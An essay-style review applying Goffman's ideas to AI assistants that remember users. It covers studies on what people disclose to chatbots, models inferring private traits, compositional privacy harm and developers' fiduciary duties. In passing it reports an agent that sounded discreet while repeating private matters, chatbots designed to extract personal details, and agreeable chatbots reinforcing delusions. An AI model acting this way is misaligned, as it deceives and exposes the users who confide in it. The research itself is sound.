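Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Clones*, provide some early evidence about software that speaks for people. They interviewed 32 social media users about eight imagined uses of an AI clone, a program that learns from a person's messages to talk like them. One participant feared that a clone might address a colleague they had known for a week like a childhood friend. Liu and colleagues conclude that context collapse could spread to one-to-one messages. The participants whom the clones would represent all expected to take responsibility for such a mistake, and most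 would have contacted the other person directly to correct it.

Some participants also felt they would have to behave more like their clone to seem consistent to people who had talked to it. Goffman's account does not obviously predict that a person would limit her own behavior to match a program meant to imitate her. However, most of the interviews dealt with sketches, and only six participants had a working clone, which their friends tried for five minutes each. The study is therefore better evidence of people's fears about such agents than of the agents' actual effects.

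### Why an assistant is not an audience

The head teacher can pass the teacher over for promotion, and parents can gossip about her. Her assistant has no standing in her social circle, so it cannot snub her socially or think less of her at work, whatever it has stored about her. She should feel less need to hold back with it.

Van Nuenen and colleagues make a similar point about their own evidence. An AI conducted all the interviews, and workers told it things they hid from their managers. One software developer had finished in 16 minutes a task that was supposed to take much longer, and kept the rest of the day for a long weekend. Van Nuenen and colleagues attribute this candour to the interviewer having no stake in anyone's competence and no power to punish. They may be right, but the participants had agreed to the publication of their transcripts, so they were still speaking to human readers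 other than their bosses. Because the study had no human interviewer for comparison, it can't show how much the AI contributed, and the developer might have told a human stranger the same story.

Liv is a partial exception. One friend insisted that it was "one of us", another checked that it was all right after an outage, and the mother was hurt when it didn't react to her baby's photograph. Borges and Gill attribute this to design choices such as giving it a human name, a phone number and a place in the group, since the same model in a plain chat window had no such effect on Borges. The evidence comes only from the agent's builder and twelve people who met it in his group chats, so we can't tell how often this would happen elsewhere. Still, the evidence makes it hard to claim that an assistant can never have standing. If the teacher's colleagues got used to such an assistant in the staff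 group chat, she might well start to care how she appeared to it.

An assistant also has no front of its own to protect. A lawyer who gossips loses clients, so a client's secret is, in Goffman's terms, entrusted to him. Nothing comparable happens to a model that mentions the antidepressant to a parent, so every secret it holds is a free one. Liv turned away requests for gossip with "what happens in the DMs stays in the DMs", but it had already told the group about the family call. An assistant can evidently sound discreet without being discreet, so users have reason to judge it by what it passes on.

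The teacher's colleague, pharmacist and fellow comic each knew one part of her life, and would have forgotten most of it by now. A single assistant replaces all three. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) describes a related change, in which an assistant takes over the intermediate steps in what a person does and so collapses some of the settings those steps used to pass through. Context collapse on social media merged audiences, but an assistant can merge a person's helpers while her audiences stay separate. The nearest figure in Goffman is the spouse who hears about the office and sees the home, although a spouse, unlike the assistant, does not usually answer the school's email.

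### Harmless facts that add up

The vague reply about Thursday evenings and early starts does not mention anything private. *InferPriv* (2026), a test of what assistants reveal indirectly, lists similar clues. A request for a quiet room with blackout curtains, away from the lifts, suggests insomnia. Requests for pasteurised food, an aisle seat and easy access to a toilet suggest pregnancy. A filter for the words "insomnia" and "pregnant" would let all these requests through, but an assistant that left out the room requirements would book the wrong room. Because an assistant can avoid every leak by doing nothing, *InferPriv* measures completed tasks and leaks together.

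These are Goffman's latent secrets. A parent who sees one email is unlikely to infer anything from it, but the assistant has all the emails and chats, and language models are good at such inferences. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine personal attributes from each of 240 artificial conversations. For attributes related to mental health, its first guess was right 74.6% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.3% of the time. Real people may be harder to read, since 97.5% of the artificial conversations contained a disclosure of a mental health condition, compared with 57.5% in the comparison set.

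Models also infer things that are false. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examined the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of their 1.24 million messages contained personal information. Even after what users had said about themselves was removed, a model still inferred traits from the remaining text. It classified half of the women as men, got the nationality of about half of the Pakistani users wrong, often labelling them American or British, and did not correctly identify the age of anyone 45 or over.

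Goffman's performers try to hide facts they know about. The teacher has no reason to expect an assistant to get her wrong, but her comedy gives it many chances to do so. A model that treats Dot's routine as autobiography might store a note that the user is twice divorced and drinks at work. If that note reached the school, it could do more harm than any true fact about her.

Facts that are harmless separately can also become harmful when someone combines them. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios in which several AI agents each held part of the information. In their example, one agent has customers' names, another has their purchases and a third has insurance claims. Anyone who questions all three can learn that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and infer that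 he is probably worried about his heart.

When the agents reasoned step by step before answering, two of the models blocked only 31–39% of the questions that led to something sensitive. Asking each agent to consider what the questioner might be after raised this to 89–97%, but it also made the agents less useful, as success on harmless requests fell from 65–76% to 53–62%. Patil and colleagues gave their attacker a correct plan of what to ask, so the test shows how much a well-prepared attacker could learn. The teacher's assistant already has all the pieces of information, so no attacker is needed to gather them.

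*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) calls the result compositional privacy harm and gives it three conditions: each step is lawful on its own, the harm would not occur if any step were missing, and the outcome breaks the norms of the setting where the person first shared the information, with a real effect on that person. In the paper's hypothetical example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to declare the illness to an insurer. They tell a chatbot with memory that they fear the cancer will return, and later ask it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot leaves the illness itself out of the answers it drafts, but it describes a gap in the applicant's career as "health-related" and says that they still go to hospital for routine follow-ups. The insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates the applicant as a higher risk.

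A security review would find nothing wrong with the chatbot or the insurer's software. One objection is that the fault lies entirely in the drafting. A competent insurance adviser who knew about the cancer would also have known the law, and would have left out the follow-ups if the form allowed it. KC and colleagues consider a legal version of this objection, that using the old chat for the form already breaks the rule that data should be used only for the purpose for which it was collected. They answer that a company can define that purpose as "personalised assistance", which covers both conversations. This is a good answer about the law, but the objection still seems right about the help itself, because the chatbot did a service specialist's job badly for its client.

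### The provider as an audience

The company behind the assistant has staff who can, in principle, form an opinion of the teacher and act on it. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that discussions of users and their assistants too often leave this third party in the background. The developer decides what the assistant remembers, how it behaves and when it intervenes, and can change any of this later. Users cannot inspect the company's training data or monitoring, or check for themselves whether the system is working in their interests.

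Goffman's psychotherapists could talk to their supervisors, and a patient might accept that because the supervisor was also bound to silence. A provider can make the same promise, and it may have good reasons to look at conversations. Lange thinks developers should watch for harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice, such as delusions that an agreeable chatbot reinforces over several weeks. But protecting the teacher this way requires watching her more closely, and Lange acknowledges that the ability to observe people more closely is itself a form of power over them.

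Goffman's account predicts that users who think of the company while they type will be cautious, as people are in front of an audience. If they think only of the assistant, they may speak as freely as they would to a confidant, even though the company keeps the record. Experiments and interviews could show which of these happens.

### Discretion without an audience

Goffman based the specialist's duty of discretion on the imbalance in what specialist and client know about each other, not on the specialist being an audience. That imbalance is greater with an assistant, which may hold years of information about a person's life and has no private life of its own to reveal in return. On his account, then, telling an assistant about the tablets is different from writing in a diary, and the assistant owes the teacher discretion even if it isn't an audience.

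It is less clear who owes the duty, since a model can't be sued or struck off. Lange assigns it to the developer, arguing that the developer of an assistant people use over a long period is a fiduciary, someone who must act in the interest of a person who depends on their judgement. Power over someone is not enough, since employers have power over their staff and are not their fiduciaries. A fiduciary must also have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act for the other person. In Lange's view, developers do this when they design an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for the user, and so invite people to rely on it. His argument covers a general-purpose assistant once someone has used it for months and entrusted it with personal context.

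The developer therefore has four duties. Loyalty requires the developer not to put its own interests before the user's, and care requires competent and informed judgement. Good faith limits the purposes for which the developer may change the system, and candour requires telling users what they need to know to protect themselves. A developer can breach loyalty without hurting anyone, just as a trustee who puts trust money into a business from which she profits does wrong even if the business thrives.

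The law on these questions is unsettled. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI. If it did, an assistant could not pass a user's information to third parties without explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) starts from the law of agency, under which the benefits of an agent's work should go to the person it acts for. A shopping agent with secret instructions to favour certain sellers would violate that principle.

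The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that digital services should be "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that such companies have conflicts of interest built into their business, that nobody could enforce the duty on that scale, and that the label might hinder stronger regulation. Lange tries to avoid these objections by limiting his claim to assistants that people rely on over time. That makes the duty easier to justify, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a company that profits when people keep talking to its assistant still decides how the assistant talks.

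Loyalty also does little to address the problem with the teacher's email. Nobody betrayed her, and the reply about her medication was an attempt to help her. A loyal but tactless secretary could have sent it. The reply was written without regard for who would read it, a failure that fits better under the duty of care. Lange applies that duty mainly to harms that build up slowly, but it could also cover a company that lets an assistant answer people's mail without checking whether it can tell a parent from a friend.

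## Experiments on what people tell a machine

Researchers can test whether people manage impressions in front of a machine by giving everyone the same machine and changing only what participants believe about it. A team at the University of Southern California did this in 2014 with a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen who asked people about their health.

### One interviewer, two explanations

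Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for *It's Only a Computer*. (Later papers usually cite the journal version, which has Lucas as first author.) The interviewer began by asking people where they came from, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished by asking what they were most proud of. It nodded, smiled and said it was sorry when people told it bad news.

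The experimenters told some participants that artificial intelligence chose the interviewer's replies. They told the others that the interviewer was a puppet and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. They told everyone that the interview was anonymous and that nobody else would be in the room. In both groups, software ran some of the interviews and a hidden operator ran the rest.

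People who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged, scoring 16.5 on a questionnaire against 18.6 for the others. They also scored lower on a scale of impression management, 56.3 against 59.8, though this difference only just reached statistical significance. Who really ran the interviewer made no difference to either score. Gratch and colleagues give the effect on fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but their test statistic implies about 0.39, close to the 0.37 they report for impression management.

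The analysis covers at most 145 of the 239 people. Gratch and colleagues excluded some sessions that went wrong and anyone who afterwards gave the wrong answer about who had controlled the interviewer. Excluding people based on what they came to believe can make randomly assigned groups less alike. Both scores also come from questionnaires, so they measure how people felt about disclosing rather than how much they disclosed. One participant who knew of the listeners, however, complained that "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

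The result supports the prediction that people tell a discreet helper more, but "discreet" here means only that nobody was judging them as they answered. Both groups knew they were in a study, so even those who believed they were talking to a computer could expect a researcher to look at their answers later. Gratch and colleagues compare this with a survey method in which respondents write down an answer and seal it in an envelope. People answer more honestly that way, even though they know somebody will open the envelope. Similarly, a user who knows that a company keeps her chats may still be frank because nobody is reading while she types.

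### Being polite to a computer

Older research seemed to suggest the opposite. In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, a claim known as "computers are social actors". They reasoned that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so people respond to a computer's praise much as they would to a person's.

The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught students some facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated its performance on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in the next room. The first group gave it 5.6 and the second 4.5. People are similarly kinder about a teacher when the teacher asks. In Goffman's terms, the students treated the computer next door as a separate audience.

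Each group had only ten students. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the procedure with 132 people, and both groups gave the computer 5.7. Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop when they get used to it.

Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people now assume all computers are connected and were being polite to both. The scores fit this rather well, since 5.7 is close to what the polite students gave in 1994 and far from what the franker ones gave. But students in different countries, almost thirty years apart, may use a rating scale differently. If Heyselaar's explanation is right, the later participants treated the two computers as a single audience.

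A person can thank a chatbot and still tell it about a drinking problem they would hide from a doctor, because politeness and fear of judgement depend on different things. A machine that talks about itself and asks for an opinion encourages politeness, whatever the user believes about it. Fear of judgement depends more on whether the user thinks someone is there to judge.

In *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018) asked students about their health and about their drinking, which the students found more sensitive. Some students talked to a program that gave stock replies, and others to one whose replies fitted what they had just said. On the sensitive questions, students gave answers that made them look better when the program's replies were relevant. Giving the program a face had a weaker effect. A machine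 may therefore lose some of its advantage over a human interviewer as it gets better at conversation, and current assistants converse far better than any program available to Schuetzler and colleagues.

It is unclear how far the old finding applies to current assistants. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* acknowledges the failed replication but still expects people to treat language models socially, because chatbots are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. Robots also give rich cues, but in *One size fits all?*, an experiment on small acts of consideration, people were less considerate towards robots than towards other people.

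### When the machine is the judge

People perform for a machine that can decide something about them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) studied how people present themselves when they know that AI will assess them, for example for a job. The project included twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants (University of St.Gallen, *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*). People tried to look more analytical and less intuitive for AI than for a human assessor because they believed that AI values analysis most (Rotterdam School of Management, 2025).

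This is impression management in Goffman's full sense, including a guess about what the audience wants to see. It suggests that how people present themselves depends more on whether the audience is judging or helping them than on whether it is a person or a machine. Someone who asks an assistant to improve a job application has little reason to impress it, but would have good reason to if the employer used the same assistant to rank applicants.

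### Chatbots compared with people

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people tell a chatbot more than they tell a person when nobody is being assessed. In a study published in 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner asked participants to talk about either a worry or their schedule for the day. All the partners were human, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a chatbot, as Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. Talking about feelings had similar effects whether participants believed their partner was a chatbot or a person, according to *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on memory in AI companions.

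Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) expected people to feel less inhibited with a chatbot, but found no sign of it in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with being asked whether they ever saw or heard things that others don't. Some imagined a doctor in the room, some saw a text chat with a doctor, and some saw the same chat with a bot. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 for the doctor in the room, 4.23 for the doctor by text and 3.85 for the chatbot. The chatbot's average was moderately lower than that of the doctor in the room (by 0.59 standard deviations), but not significantly different statistically from that of the doctor by text.

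Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but these figures don't support a claim that strong. The study meant to isolate the effect of a machine by comparing messages typed by a doctor with messages from a bot, but participants in both groups tended to think they had been chatting with a machine. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that they had was 5.1 for the doctor's messages and 5.9 for the bot's. The remaining finding is that participants preferred a doctor they imagined seeing in person, and no one in the study actually disclosed anything.

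Rogers and Carlsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, compared real answers by randomly assigning 41 university students to a text interview with either a trained but inexperienced human interviewer or a small language model. The students wrote about 65% more in total for the AI, but it asked more than twice as many questions in roughly the same time, and their answers to each question were, if anything, shorter. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. A machine may be easier to ignore than a person, and if so, people feel less need to be agreeable to it even when they tell it more.

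How a chatbot is presented also affects what people tell it. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, people disclosed more when the chatbot had a human name and a matching introduction, even if they suspected it was a bot. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* measured closeness rather than disclosure, and found that the AI had this advantage only when people thought it was human. Both results fit poorly with the idea that people open up because they know nobody is there. Perhaps fear of judgement makes people disclose less, the hope of being understood makes them disclose more, and a label can change both.

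In *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?*, a counselling agent made students more willing to disclose, partly because they felt it understood them. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots built to extract personal details and found that several strategies significantly increased what people revealed. It also found a gap between how well people understood the risk and how they behaved. A designer can therefore get people to reveal more by making a chatbot seem discreet, whether or not it is.

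### Telling people that the chatbot will remember

None of these chatbots had a past with the user. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) reports an experiment with a chatbot closer to an assistant with persistent memory. In it, 127 Americans talked to a chatbot twice, about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a friendly stranger that would forget the conversation, and to the other half as a companion that would remember it. In the companion group's second session, the first day's chat was displayed above the new one. The chatbot asked about loneliness and lost relationships in one session and about books, music, sport and cooking in the other, with the order of the sessions randomized.

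People asked about loneliness on the first day were more comfortable with the chatbot that would forget (5.9 out of 7) than with the one that would remember (5.2). When people talked about books and music first, this difference disappeared, and they enjoyed the second conversation more with the chatbot that remembered. One participant said these safe topics had made it easier to open up the next day. Others who had the remembering chatbot kept their answers vague or left out names.

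Memory therefore made people warier at the start, but a day of small talk removed the difference in comfort. Memory made no significant difference to how honest people said they had been or to how much they wrote, though on average they wrote more to the chatbot without memory (84 words against 71). Nearly everyone claimed to be very honest, which left little room for a difference in honesty to appear. Cox and colleagues also changed several things at once, since "stranger" and "companion" suggest different relationships even without any mention of memory. The conversations were also short, typically about three minutes.

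### Switching memory on and off

Cox and colleagues varied what people believed about a chatbot's memory, but the chatbot made very little use of it. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) varied whether an assistant could use its memory. Most of its evidence comes from simulation. A language model played 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes, such as age, income and health insurance, taken from a real respondent to a US census survey. Each simulated user had 80 conversations with an assistant that could read summaries of their earlier conversations, and 80 with an assistant that could not. The software kept summaries in both cases, and a model then tried to infer the user's attributes from them.

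Across four assistants, the model correctly guessed an average of about 59% of the attributes when the assistant had used its memory and 53% when it had not. The simulated users' opening messages were equally revealing in both cases. The difference appeared only after the assistant replied, because it relied on earlier facts in its replies. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts. In a later conversation, the assistant assumes the user does shift work, and the user confirms it and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary. Declining to answer did not help much. When a simulated user would not discuss health insurance, the model's next guess leaned towards the user having none.

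Language models playing users may be more obliging than people, so Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight human participants. Each discussed matters from their own life in 30 sessions, and the assistant's access to memory alternated between on and off every five sessions. The participants knew that access would vary but not when. The researchers asked them not to state any of eight facts, including their age, income and occupation.

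By the end, the model had inferred between three and six of the eight facts about each person. It first guessed a fact correctly 31 times after sessions with memory on and 7 times after sessions with memory off, and the memory-on count was higher for every participant. For seven participants, the model correctly inferred at least one fact that they did not remember stating. The assistant had mentioned or assumed such facts 214 times with memory on and 54 times with it off. Participants left about 80% of these remarks uncorrected in both cases.

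With eight participants, the pilot can show the direction of an effect but not its size. Participants were trying to withhold a few facts but revealed them while attending to something else, which neither confiding nor performing explains. Goffman's performers also reveal things by accident, but their listeners don't usually write down what went unchallenged and build the next conversation on it. Because participants did not know when memory was on, the pilot cannot show whether knowing would have made them more careful.

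### Beyond a short conversation with a stranger

Longer studies show no clear pattern in what happens as people get to know a machine. Gratch and colleagues cite one in which, over time, patients gave more socially desirable answers to a virtual human and fewer to a text system. *Before Bringing It Up* describes a three-week study in which people made deeper disclosures to a chatbot that talked about itself. Heyselaar cites another three-week study, in which people felt less intimacy with a chatbot friend after each conversation.

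Most laboratory participants also have little to gain by being frank. Unlike a lawyer's client, a paid volunteer loses nothing by answering vaguely. Being frank also carries little risk, because the interviewer is a stranger with no connection to the volunteer's employer or family. The people in Kaneko and colleagues' pilot did bring real problems, but they were told to withhold certain facts. These experiments are therefore better evidence about how people answer a machine's questions than about how they ask a machine for help.

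These experiments also leave open how much people's answers depend on who will read them. *Measuring the "Interaction Gap" in Drama Therapy with AI* (Kang, 2026) proposes having patients play the same role with an AI partner and a human one, and comparing how they present themselves. Kang treats both as performances under different social pressures, and does not assume that patients show their truer selves to the AI. But a patient who knows that the therapist will study the AI session may become guarded there too. As one remedy, Kang suggests showing the therapist only summary measures and never the transcript. An experiment could test the effect of the therapist's access by giving everyone the same assistant and telling some of them, at random, that their therapist would read the chats.

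## Interviews and surveys of people whose assistants remember them

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells users who will read their chats, so they have to imagine a reader. Disabled people have had more practice at this than most, because many have spent years deciding whom to tell about a disability and how to word it. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and what happens when the assistant remembers it.

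The interviews lasted about an hour each. Most participants used an assistant at least twice a week, and two had sharply cut back their use. The interviewer uses a wheelchair and told participants so, which probably made them franker. She sometimes prompted them with her own experiences, such as an assistant that mentioned her typing speed in unrelated emails, so a few of their examples followed one of hers.

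### Needs rather than diagnoses

When the interviewer asked participants whether they had told an assistant about their disability, half of them first described an instruction they had given it. A blind participant tells the assistant to leave out stray asterisks, which interfere with a screen reader. A wheelchair user asked for accessible outings but never named their underlying condition, which they had also never named to their employer of five and a half years. A participant with multiple sclerosis and a related anxiety disorder saw no need to mention the anxiety when formatting a bibliography, but did mention it when asking for feedback on a piece of writing, so that the assistant would be gentle.

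Participants named a diagnosis when the question was medical, or when they expected the name to replace a long explanation. The name wasn't always enough. One participant had told an assistant about their spinal muscular atrophy, and it still warned them not to stand up too quickly, although they cannot stand.

Users have to volunteer all this because the assistant doesn't ask, so they have to guess beforehand what will matter. When people talk to each other, a question or a glance at a wheelchair often settles whether to mention a disability.

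### The assistant or the company

Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people. They said the assistant needed the information, didn't judge them, and couldn't make things awkward afterwards. One blind participant would rather tell an AI than a rideshare driver, because drivers had cancelled after learning that their passenger was blind. A wheelchair user who employs caregivers has to think about that relationship before telling a caregiver anything, but tells the AI everything unfiltered. All six knew a company was behind the assistant, and two worried about it, but none said this changed what they told the assistant about their disability.

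Three others told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted, because they were thinking of the company behind the assistant. One, who works in assistive technology, was not confident that the platforms protect people's data. Another described a history of data breaches and had never told an assistant about being hard of hearing. But hearing loss makes little difference to a typed chat, so there was also little reason to mention it.

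Taheri and colleagues conclude that these nine people had similar norms but applied them to different recipients. Those who had the assistant in mind treated it as a discreet and knowledgeable helper. Those who had the company in mind didn't want their data tied to their name, used without restriction or kept forever, which is what people usually expect of institutions. The grouping is the researchers' interpretation of the interviews, and two of the three cautious participants were among the lightest users. Twelve interviews can't show whether distrust kept them away from assistants or whether they distrusted something they hardly used.

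The participant with multiple sclerosis avoided the assistant because it might judge them. They had once asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit someone who needs people not to criticise them, and it answered, in effect, that they should learn to handle feedback better. They now use it without an account so that it can't build up a picture of them to evaluate. An assistant's lack of standing in a user's life protects them from the consequences of its bad opinion, but reading that opinion can still hurt, as it did here with no job or friendship at stake.

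Another participant had written their disability into an assistant's standing instructions so they wouldn't have to explain it again. They later applied for an internship at the company behind one of their assistants, got a quick rejection, and wondered whether someone there had looked at their chats. Nothing suggests that anyone had. But this is the only case in the study where the company was an audience in Goffman's full sense, because it was judging the applicant. The three cautious participants weren't trying to impress the company and only wanted it to know less about them.

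Whether a user has an audience depends on which recipient one means. A user may tell an assistant about a disability in confidence, but the message can also become part of a company's records, and the user can't send it to the assistant alone.

Some people keep both recipients in mind. Chiu and Foote (2026), in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, interviewed 15 users of companion apps such as Replika, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. These users talked to their companions about their health, feelings and families, partly because a bot has no friends to tell. One said there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody." Yet many gave the app a false name or withheld identifying details such as photographs, full names and social security numbers.

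Alice did the same on BabyCentre when she discussed her trouble conceiving. The method suits a companion app but hardly suits a connected agent, which needs the user's real email account to be useful. Even in ordinary chats, one of Taheri and colleagues' cautious participants thought the service could probably identify who was typing.

Users who hold back also give up some of the assistant's help. The participant who works in assistive technology pointed out that they could hold back because they had a sighted spouse and a paid service that describes things to blind people. Others have fewer alternatives. In *I Don't Trust It, But I Use It*, a study of seven focus groups with 20 disabled people, many participants were sceptical of generative AI but kept using it because they needed to. A frank chat is therefore poor evidence that the user trusts the company that stores it.

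### When the assistant brings it up again

Seven participants in Taheri and colleagues' study were glad when an assistant carried information about their disability or their body into later chats. They didn't have to explain it again, which matters a good deal to someone who types slowly or has given the same explanation for years. One was pleased when ChatGPT remembered their wheelchair and offered accessible ideas without a reminder. Another complained that a smart speaker could never remember that its owner was blind. Taheri and colleagues argue that memory is an accessibility feature for such users, and that designers who weaken it to protect privacy should recognize the burden this puts on them.

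The same memory also brought up facts where participants didn't want them. Taheri and colleagues call this drift and describe three patterns.

- **Over-anchoring** means applying a stored fact to everything. The wheelchair user who employs caregivers had told an assistant that they prepare things in the morning. Whenever it now suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the cap on the bottle, even when no caregiver is there. The user has given up correcting it and scrolls past.
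- **Misattribution** means storing somebody else's information as the user's own. A participant who does research for clients found that the assistant had recorded them as working for organisations they had never worked for.
- **Bleed** means that a fact crosses a boundary the user has set up. The wheelchair user keeps one persona for nutrition and another for mental health in the same assistant. They asked it, outside both, where to have dinner with a friend, and it objected that the restaurants didn't fit their diet. "I'm not asking the diet one!" they told the interviewer.

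When a stored fact from one part of a user's life appears in an answer about another, researchers who test models call the failure cross-domain leakage.

The fourth prediction was that users would dislike being reminded of another self, even in private. These interviews support only a weaker claim. Participants welcomed relevant reminders but disliked irrelevant ones, mostly for wasting their time. Two of them named relevance as their test, and one of the two also wanted the assistant to explain why it was raising something. The participant with the spinal cord injury couldn't imagine minding, even if the assistant tailored advice meant for a friend.

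However, disability is an awkward test of this prediction. Someone who uses a wheelchair at the doctor's also uses it at dinner, so a reminder of it at dinner needn't bring back a different self. By contrast, the teacher whose assistant suggests opening an algebra lesson with Dot Marlowe's joke has worked to keep Dot out of the classroom. Among the 12 participants, the closest to her was the one who wanted accessible ideas. They didn't mind the assistant knowing about their skin problems, but might not want it to remember questions about "feminine health".

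A closer parallel comes from *Context Collapse: Barriers to Adoption for Generative AI in Workplace Settings*, for which Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals in the United States and Canada who often used generative AI. One, a dog trainer and musician, was talking to a chatbot about something else when it asked how he had enjoyed an event he had taken part in. The only source he could find for this was an old Instagram post or flyer. He said it was as if a stranger had walked up and asked, and that "it was just weird." His unease fits the prediction, but it may have come from not knowing where the chatbot got the information.

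### Keeping things apart by hand

Moss and colleagues argue that AI tools now cause context collapse for professionals, much as social media did for its users. A hypothetical lawyer who must not confuse two clients with very similar documents illustrates their concern well, but most of the real cases involve bad answers. A radiologist looking into a middle-aged man's scan got suggestions about children's diseases. A research analyst who wanted doctors working in nuclear medicine got physicists with doctorates. Nobody in these cases learned anything about anybody, so the cases are closer to a muddled search than to a remark reaching the wrong audience.

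Another problem in the study does come from memory. A biologist once told ChatGPT that a certain technique suited one type of experiment. When the biologist later asked for new ideas, ChatGPT kept recommending that technique, apparently because nobody had told it otherwise. Moss and colleagues call this "context rot", meaning that stored information loses its value as the circumstances that gave it meaning change. For example, an assistant shouldn't keep adjusting a host's shopping for a guest's allergy after the dinner is over.

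Memory can also help someone perform for an audience. A physician who had stored hundreds of pages of their own writing in ChatGPT's memory had it write answers for a university department's Instagram feature. The physician thought the answers sounded exactly right and changed very little. The same physician chose other styles for other uses, training a private chatbot to be blunt and irreverent and asking for formal technical language in notes to other doctors.

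Moss and colleagues found that users do most of the work of keeping contexts separate, by managing their chat threads carefully or using different tools for different jobs. The wheelchair user in Taheri and colleagues' study, who worked in software for 15 years, goes further than most, using one assistant for business and another for personal life, with separate instances for separate clients. They would rather correct an assistant that knows too little than undo a wrong connection it has made.

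The first prediction described this kind of sorting, but users often do it for another reason. Goffman's performers keep audiences apart to protect an impression, whereas this user keeps assistants apart mainly to get better answers, and the advice about dinner hadn't spoiled any impression. Only two of the 12 participants sorted in this way, and those who did the most to control what their assistants knew were the most technically skilled. The prediction therefore holds for some users' behaviour, but a researcher can't assume that someone with two accounts is using them to protect an impression.

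Chiu and Foote's participants tended to be cautious and businesslike with ChatGPT, which one called a "very intelligent box", and more open with a companion that felt like a person. From Goffman's account, one would expect people to divide what they disclose among helpers in some such way. But these participants chose where to confide based on how friendly the product seemed, and users can't tell from that where their information goes.

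The interviewer suggested a control on each message that would let users mark what the assistant should remember. Eight participants discussed it, and four declined it for different reasons.

The wheelchair user objected that nobody can specify in advance when a fact will be relevant. They could say that the business assistant never needs to know about their diet, but they couldn't say when it would need to know about their caregivers. The participant with the spinal cord injury doesn't notice when an assistant saves something, so they wouldn't notice if it didn't. A blind participant was content with things as they were. Another didn't want an assistant to remember them at all and was willing to repeat themselves.

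The objection about relevance is the strongest, because it applies even to a careful user. Goffman's performers could usually see who was present when they spoke, but a person who marks a message has to decide about a setting that doesn't exist yet. Of the other four, one liked the idea, one thought the model needed better training, and two preferred a different control, such as a single button for the whole chat or a time limit.

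People whose assistants forget may want them to remember. For *Beyond the Hype*, Joy, Sheehan and Ammari (2026) interviewed nine men who were early adopters of devices and services such as the Rabbit R1, a handheld AI assistant. One man dictated his reflections to the R1 on his daily walks. It kept a transcript he could look up, but what he said on one walk didn't affect its responses on the next. He had hoped for something more like a companion.

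Several of the nine interviewees seemed indifferent to privacy. Joy and colleagues think this was less indifference than a lack of means, because the devices gave people no useful way to control what was kept. Their apparent indifference would then be another consequence of having no way to sort information. This generous reading may be right, but the interviews can't confirm it. Some of the indifference may have been real, since one man joked that he would welcome more targeted advertisements and may have meant it.

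### Performing for a companion

On Character.AI, users talk to characters they or other users have written, and often play a part themselves. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, studied 22,374 posts from the service's main Reddit forum. They developed their categories by hand on a sample of posts, then had a language model label the rest. About 5% of the posts were about a persona the user adopted. Some users played themselves with a few magic powers, while others played dragons or ghosts. One user who was already questioning their gender tried male pronouns with the bots, liked them, and came to see that they were trans.

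Ma and colleagues describe these users as both performers and directors. The users write the character's personality, supply sample dialogue, and edit or replace replies they don't like. Because they can rewrite their audience's reactions, they are closer to people rehearsing alone than to Goffman's performers, who have to win over an audience that may not believe them.

Users still care how the bot reacts. Some were pleased when a bot praised a body they had described as heavier than before. One user, in a scene with an unfaithful partner, burst into tears when the bot told them they had not been enough. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that users have nobody to perform for. Like the participant who feared ChatGPT's judgement, these users were affected even though no person was responding.

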